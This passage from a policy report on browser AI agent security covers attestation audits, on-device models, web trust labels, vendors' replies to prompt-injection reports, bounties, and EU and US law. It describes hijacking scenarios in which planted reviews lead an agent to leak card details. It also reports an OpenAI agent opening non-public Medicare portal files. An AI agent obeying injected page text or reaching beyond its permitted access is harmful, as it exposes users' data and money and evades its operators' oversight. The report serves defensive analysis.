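- The measurement left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. An attacker could have added a fake device to these tables and used it to read protected memory.
- The app relied on the security patch level that the server's firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could claim to be up to date.
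- Attestations contained no timestamp or random value from the phone. An attacker who broke into a server once could have reused its attestation and keys on a fake server indefinitely.

Meta fixed all four. For the last one, it now includes a random value from the phone's connection in each attestation, so a copied attestation won't work on another connection. Of the 28 issues, Meta resolved 16 completely and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were less serious. NCC Group reviewed the same system and listed another 21 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

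The reviewers regard these as mistakes in implementation rather than flaws in the basic idea, and expect other companies to repeat them. The audit supports both views of attestation, since it found dangerous errors that a user's app would have accepted as valid and led Meta to fix them before anyone's messages were at risk. But Meta commissioned the review and gave the reviewers access. Independent researchers have a harder job, partly because they need to be able to reproduce the server software, which Trail of Bits says is still difficult to do in full.

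### What attestation would do for a browser agent

Attestation identifies the code a server runs, but it wouldn't stop a stranger from manipulating the model. Suppose the earbuds agent ran on servers like Apple's, and the stranger's review caused its model to choose to post the card details as a reply. The server would still run the software in the log, return the model's actions to the browser, and delete its copy of the data, but the browser would post the card details.

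Apple's rule against keeping data should suit an agent in the user's own browser. The browser can store the record of the task and resend the relevant parts with each request, and it could also store memories on the device. A cloud browser would be much harder to fit into this design. It has to hold the user's logins for the whole task and contact whatever websites the task needs, so data has many more ways to leave.

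Deleting all records also weakens security. A provider that keeps them can search them when it learns of a new attack, find other victims and retrain its model. OpenAI may keep even temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Magic Mirror Security. Instead of keeping records, a provider could run its classifiers inside the protected servers, as Google does with the filters that check its model's answers. This would catch some attacks, but the provider would learn little about those the classifiers miss.

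It is unclear whether any browser agent on sale in late 2026 runs on attested servers. The terms for Atlas and Claude described above are promises about retention and training that a user's device can't enforce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented outside testing of Comet.

Apple has come closest, with a 2026 extension of its system to Google's data centres. Its announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, lists agentic tool use, in which a model chooses and operates software tools, among the tasks that will run there. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors, which partly answers the objection about trusting a single chip designer. The announcement covers Apple's own AI features, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

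Companies could also attest the guardrail itself. According to NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025), the second WhatsApp audit covered public proofs for the prompts given to language models, as well as the instructions for an "Output Guard" model. Such proofs could let outsiders confirm which instructions a guard is using. For a browser agent, outsiders could also check that the classifier a laboratory tested in March is the one protecting users in June. The proofs wouldn't show how many attacks the classifier misses, and publishing the classifier in full would help attackers practise against it.

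Attestation should be worth more for a deterministic guardrail, because an auditor could combine it with a proof about the guardrail's code.

### Running the model on the user's own device

Running the model locally avoids sending data to the provider's servers. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes an extension that runs entirely in the browser. It learns the user's search preferences from their feedback, and a small language model uses these to suggest next steps. In a three-week study with 18 people, the extension made searching measurably more efficient. However, assisting with search is much easier than completing a purchase across several unfamiliar pages.

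Apple and Google both seem to think today's local models are too weak for harder tasks. Apple runs some models on its devices but uses the cloud for agentic tool use. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says developers traditionally kept sensitive data such as screen contents on the device, but newer assistants need deeper reasoning. Both companies would presumably save money by using the customer's hardware, so their choice is decent evidence that local models are less capable than cloud models, though it doesn't show how large the gap is for browsing.

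A small model may also be easier to fool. In Anthropic's 2025 tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded more often against Sonnet 4.5 than against the larger Opus 4.5. Both are cloud models, and a model that fits on a laptop could well do worse. Running the model locally would then expose less data to the provider but leave the user more vulnerable to attackers.

Local processing is easier to check than processing on any server. Anyone with a proxy can repeat the kind of test Vekaria and colleagues ran and see whether page content leaves the computer. The test has to cover the whole browser, since a browser with a local model could still send out the address of every page the user visits.

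Developers could also split the work between the user's device and the cloud. In SPIDES, the main model receives a placeholder instead of the saved card unless it requests the card itself. If the quarantined model ran on the user's device, it could answer questions about the card while a stronger model in the cloud planned the purchase. The cloud provider would still learn that the user was buying earbuds, and would receive the card if the main model requested it. Someone would also have to test whether a small local model answers such questions reliably enough.

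## Standards, audits and liability

Even if a browser maker proves its monitor correct and runs its model on attested servers, the agent's security still depends on others. Online shops have to mark which text on their pages came from third parties. Independent testers also have to evaluate the agent, because buyers have little reason to trust the attack success rate a vendor reports for its own product.

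### What one company can't supply

The research designs describe web pages in different ways. SPIDES reads two attributes in a page's HTML, UCM uses a set of masking rules for each site, and ceLLMate uses a sitemap of requests. A shop would have to write three descriptions of its site to support them all. It gains nothing from this work until a major browser reads the descriptions, and browser makers have little reason to add support while few sites provide them.

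A shared format wouldn't by itself motivate shops to use it, and SPIDES may discourage them. Suppose two shops are on the user's list of trusted sites, and only one labels its reviews as untrusted. Once the agent reads a review there, SPIDES asks the user before any purchase. At the other shop, SPIDES treats the unlabeled reviews as trusted, so the sale goes through without a prompt. A shop that cares mostly about sales would leave the labels off. Browser makers could reverse this incentive by admitting only labeled sites to the list, but users would then see more prompts at every shop without labels.

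Testing has a similar problem. Parker writes that the Chrome team measures the success rate of Google's automated attacks after each engineering change, but his post doesn't give the rate. Zenity and PromptArmor, which both sell security products, publish findings about other companies' agents. The firms that reviewed Google's and WhatsApp's private servers worked for the companies they reviewed. All of these findings may be right, but a buyer choosing between two agents needs one tester to attack both in the same way.

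A useful standard would specify the attacker's resources, for example 100 attempts per scenario with full knowledge of the defence, and let the tester write new attacks each time. Publishing a list of attacks wouldn't be enough, because vendors would train their models on it, and defences that stopped almost every known attack failed against attackers who adapted.

### The W3C discussion

Browser developers at a W3C session in November 2025 discussed labels that mark parts of a web page as trusted or untrusted. A participant who develops for a publisher said that "incentives don't align", because a publisher that doesn't want AI systems reading its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another participant imagined a shop that labels its real price unsafe and adds a second buy button, invisible to people, with a higher price and a "safe" label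 for agents. This participant thought a large company would suffer badly if someone noticed, but could imagine many small shops trying it.

Others defended labeling sensitive content. One participant argued that labels help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one sensitive item on a page, while a defender has to protect all of them. Someone replied that a browser can't tell an honest site's labels from a malicious site's.

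A browser could prevent the worst abuse of labels by obeying those that restrict the agent and ignoring those that grant it permissions. A shop could then mark a review as untrusted but couldn't declare its own hidden button safe. However, a publisher could still hide from the agent the text the user came for. A participant called that more or less digital rights management, meaning technology that limits what people can do with content they have obtained.

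Not every agent should follow even the restrictive labels. For example, an agent that reads pages aloud to a blind user may need to read the parts marked as sensitive.

The W3C discussion is not binding, since its minutes are a draft and the session adopted no standard. W3C's finished standards are also voluntary, although once Chrome adopts one, it soon matters to most websites.

### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

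NIST has asked companies and researchers for information on the security of AI agents. Anthropic sent its response on 9 March 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A request for information creates no duties. NIST's security frameworks are also generally voluntary for private companies, but they can become binding when a government department or a large customer writes them into a contract. The Forum considers the existing frameworks relevant to the infrastructure an agent runs on, but notes that NIST's main cybersecurity framework, first released in 2014, was not designed for what agents can now do.

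The Forum's own brief, from June 2026, describes practices that "some developers" follow. It divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool suppliers, the websites that agents visit, and users. It acknowledges that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark, and calls for benchmarks of reliability on sensitive tasks even when nobody is attacking. It also suggests web standards that would let a site declare which content it intends for AI systems.

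These requests are sensible, and the Forum's members could act on several of them now, but the brief doesn't commit them to doing so. The brief also correctly notes that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions the user has granted. But of everyone on the Forum's list, the user is the least able to test the agent before granting those permissions.

### How vendors answered outside reports

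Because there is no standard test, much of the public evidence comes from researchers who attack products and report what they find. A vendor's response to these reports is a rough sign of how it will handle the next flaw.

| Vendor | Zenity's study | University of Washington | Forever Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Patched every reported flaw | Acknowledged the report | Not tested |
| Microsoft | Didn't patch everything | Acknowledged the report | Declined the VS Code report |
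| OpenAI | Atlas flaws still open in August 2026 | Declined | No answer to a July report |
| Anthropic | Claude flaws still open in August 2026 | No reply by April 2026 | Declined |
| Perplexity | Fixed file access, after Zenity had twice got around the block | No response listed | Not tested |

The vendors other than Google said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws Zenity reported, didn't think some were worth fixing, or had seen some before, according to SC Media.

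The Washington researchers, who had found agents reading across the boundary between websites, gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe the replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection. The researchers' page lists Firefox both as declining for that reason and as not having replied. A vendor that accepts only complete attacks will not learn of a missing barrier until someone has written an injection that exploits it.

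Vendors responded less consistently to Forever, which had escaped from the browsers inside coding tools. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted as valid one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. It doesn't explain how the two reports differed. OpenAI hadn't answered a report of 27 July by 29 October, 94 days later. Cursor fixed its flaw in three weeks without replying, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, fixed the one in Copilot before Forever reported it.

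Vendors' replies to flaw reports are weak evidence of how well they protect users, because a vendor can reply thoughtfully and change nothing, or fix a flaw without replying. Their fixes are better evidence, and Google has the best record of the five vendors. But three sets of reports are a small sample, and each research team decided for itself what to count as a flaw.

### What a bounty measures

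A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. Google's bounty for Chrome's agent goes up to $20,000, though Zenity received $1,000 for its reports, according to SC Media.

Bug bounties suit deterministic guardrails. If Chrome's code is supposed to stop the agent from clicking outside its list of sites, one click outside the list proves a breach. A prompt injection that works once in 500 attempts is harder to judge, because the vendor may fail to reproduce it or may consider that rate acceptable.

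The reward also has to compete with what a criminal could earn from the flaw. Suppose an injection in a public comment captures 20 accounts and each yields $2,000. The attacker makes $40,000, twice Google's maximum reward for the same discovery. Many researchers would report it anyway, out of principle or for their reputation, but an unclaimed $20,000 bounty would not show that a breach costs more than $20,000 to find.

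### The Medicare portal

Bounties and outside research address flaws that someone was looking for. A case in Australia tested what happens when an agent does something wrong and nobody outside the company is watching.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

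Even on the most favourable dates, OpenAI learned of the agent's action more than a month after it happened. The government learned of it at least ten days after OpenAI did, and at least 72 days after the action itself. If the same delays applied to a browser agent that had leaked someone's saved password, an attacker would have had more than two months to use it.

The two delays need different remedies. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second, because such deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. To shorten the first, the company has to check what its agents have done, or the website has to recognise an agent in its own logs. Request signatures of the kind Web Bot Auth proposes would help the website do this, if the company uses them.

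OpenAI eventually found the problem, and a company that reports its own agent's misconduct deserves some credit. Heavy penalties for every disclosure would discourage companies from looking for problems. But when disclosure is voluntary, the company with the most to lose decides when to disclose.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027.

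The Act lists browsers as "important" products. The maker of an ordinary product may assess its own compliance, but a browser maker may do so only if it follows officially recognised standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body generally has to check the product. A product's category depends on its core function. Comet should therefore count as a browser, but an extension such as Claude in Chrome may count as an ordinary product, even though an agent can do much the same damage through either.

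The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to function, if the manufacturer is responsible for it. This probably includes the servers that run a browser agent's model. The manufacturer has to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, limit the ways an attacker can enter the system, and supply security updates. If it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report.

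These requirements fit deterministic guardrails fairly well. An assessor could check that embedded frames from other origins never reach the model, or that the purchase check covers every way to place an order.

Browser agents fit the EU Cyber Resilience Act badly. The Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but every vendor knows that some prompt injections succeed. If susceptibility to injection counts as such a vulnerability, it is hard to see how any current browser agent could comply. If it doesn't, the Act leaves out the main way of attacking these products. Regulators will probably look for something in between, such as a documented risk assessment with limits on what a hijacked agent can reach, but the Act specifies no acceptable attack success rate.

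### Data protection duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle personal data to use security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The regulation has applied since 2018 and doesn't mention browser agents.

That wording gives regulators some leverage as the research designs mature. A company that relied on training alone in 2025 could argue that nothing better was ready. That argument weakens once a competitor sells an agent that tracks where data came from, at a price people will pay. The regulation also requires a company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose, which is hard to reconcile with sending a whole page to a server when the task involves only one button.

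People who use an agent for purely personal matters are largely exempt from data protection law, even though their inboxes contain other people's messages, but the agent's provider is not. When a breach puts people at risk, the organisation in charge of the data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it.

The Medicare case shows a gap in this arrangement. When an outsider opens files on a government portal, a rule of this kind requires the portal's operator to report it. But the operator may not know about the access, while the company whose agent opened the files has a record of it. Requiring AI companies to notify any site their agents have entered without permission would close this gap.

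### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of AI developers, starting in 2028. It addresses the lack of an independent tester more directly than the other laws here, but the first required audits are more than a year away.

The value of an audit for browser agents will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor can check whether a company wrote and followed a safety plan without testing how the agent responds to malicious emails. To assess integrity, the auditor would need to run adaptive attacks on the finished product, with access to the model and the code that enforces the rules. To assess confidentiality, the auditor would also have to inspect the servers, as Trail of Bits did for WhatsApp.

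California's registry of AI auditors covers who does the auditing and sets no requirements for an agent's guardrails. It could help a buyer check whether the person who signed a report is a recognised auditor, but someone competent to review a hiring algorithm for bias may never have written a prompt injection. The developer also usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has long had this problem, and registration alone didn't solve it there.

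### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most closely watched court case concerns whether an agent may enter a website at all. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not allowed to use its store. The dispute centres on the line of text that browsers send to websites to identify themselves. Perplexity chose not to identify its agent in that line, though doing so would have let Amazon block the agent.

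In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, not software. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using Comet's agent as a tool.

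The court also worried that holding Perplexity liable could expose individual users to criminal liability, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026).

Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to Yona (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Amazon also shut Meta's Muse out of its store.

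At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

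The August ruling depends heavily on where the browser runs. A cloud browser contacts the website from the provider's own servers, so its provider would have a much harder time arguing that only the user had accessed the site. The court limited its decision to the facts before it and, as Retail Insight Network (2026) notes, set no broader principle about agents or about liability under other laws.

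None of this requires a guardrail, and the August ruling treats an agent that is fooled by every planted review the same as one that resists them all. The ruling may make some safeguards harder to introduce. According to Mondaq, websites are left with their terms of service and technical blocks. A block works only if the site can recognise the agent, so an agent that identifies itself accurately is the easiest to block. A vendor that wants access to Amazon therefore now has a reason to avoid signing its requests.

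The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in its store. Amazon says its concern is security. If Perplexity is even partly right, a large shop would rather keep other companies' agents out than label its pages for them.

### The harms these laws miss

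Suppose a false review leads the agent to buy the wrong earbuds, within its price limit and from a shop the user chose. No personal data has leaked, nobody has broken into a computer, and the agent's software has worked as designed. The user might have a complaint against the reviewer under consumer law, but only if someone could find the reviewer.

The laws also don't require websites to label text written by strangers, and they don't set a standard for what an approval prompt must tell the user. A vendor could comply with most of these laws even if it showed users only "Allow the agent to continue?" before every payment.

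### Liability and insurance

Liability would make whoever caused harm pay for it. This is attractive because courts don't need to decide in advance which guardrails work. A company that expects to pay for harm caused by hijacked agents has a reason to find out for itself.

The proposed class action over the page addresses that Comet allegedly kept collecting shows how strong this incentive can be. The plaintiffs seek $5,000 per violation under California's privacy law, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026). Because the sum is fixed, users don't have to prove a dollar value for any embarrassment they suffered. If a court awarded it once to each of 10,000 people, Perplexity would owe $50 million. The court has not certified a class or ruled on any claim, and Perplexity had filed no response by 30 November.

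The plaintiffs in this suit have advantages that a victim of prompt injection would lack. They know whom to sue, anyone with a proxy can test what the browser sends, and they can compare the result with a setting on the screen.

To win a legal claim, someone whose agent paid a fake invoice would have to notice the fraud and then show that the payment resulted from a defect in the agent, not from their own vague request. The best evidence would be a record of what the model read before it acted, but the vendor may hold the only copy or have deleted it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents may in future have to generate auditable records of inputs, reasons and approvals. Such records would probably help victims more than a longer list of legal claims, although they would also be another store of private data to protect.

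New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, property damage and the loss or corruption of private data, so a user whose agent deleted their family photographs could have a claim. They don't by themselves cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy, the two harms a hijacked browser agent seems most likely to cause.

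Insurance could replace the uncertain cost of future court judgments with a premium that the vendor pays now. An insurer might charge less for an agent that can't reach the user's bank, or refuse to cover one whose only protection is the model's training. Insurers have set similar terms based on fire alarms and locks.

Insurers would struggle to price this risk. If an agent has a million users and one in 10,000 loses $2,000 in a year, the expected cost is $200,000, or 20 cents per user. But every user's agent runs on the same model. If a single prompt injection in a popular forum hijacked 1% of them in one weekend, the loss at $2,000 each would be $20 million, a hundred times that year's expected cost. Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, and these wouldn't be. Insurers' loss figures would also leave out victims who never noticed.

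### Whether a certificate can keep up

Certification checks a product before anyone is hurt. It suits harms that are hard to compensate, such as a leaked diagnosis, and it gives buyers a way to compare products.

The main objection to certification is that a certificate may describe a version no longer in use. Chrome's version number rose by seven between January and July 2026. At that pace, an annual audit would examine about one version in fourteen. Vendors can also replace the model on their servers without changing the browser, so an attack success rate measured in March is weak evidence about a model deployed in April. The new model may well be better, but people outside the company would not know whether it was.

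The objection is much stronger for the model than for the code around it. If a monitor treats the model as untrusted, its certificate, like a proof, stays valid until someone changes the monitor or the software it depends on. An auditor could certify that code once and recheck each change. For the probabilistic parts, the certificate should name the exact version tested and expire when the vendor replaces it. The vendor would then have to pay for a new test with each model, which would delay some releases. Security fixes would be delayed too, so the vendor would have to release urgent patches first and have them tested afterwards.

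This would usefully reward companies for moving protection out of the model and into ordinary code, though a vendor might object. Buyers could then rely on a certificate for more than a few weeks, and insurers could base their prices on something firmer than last month's attack success rate.

Liability still applies after the model changes, which is its main advantage over a certificate, but courts take a long time to establish it. Thirteen months after Amazon sued, the court is still deciding which claims can proceed. By comparison, Atlas was on the market for only nine months.
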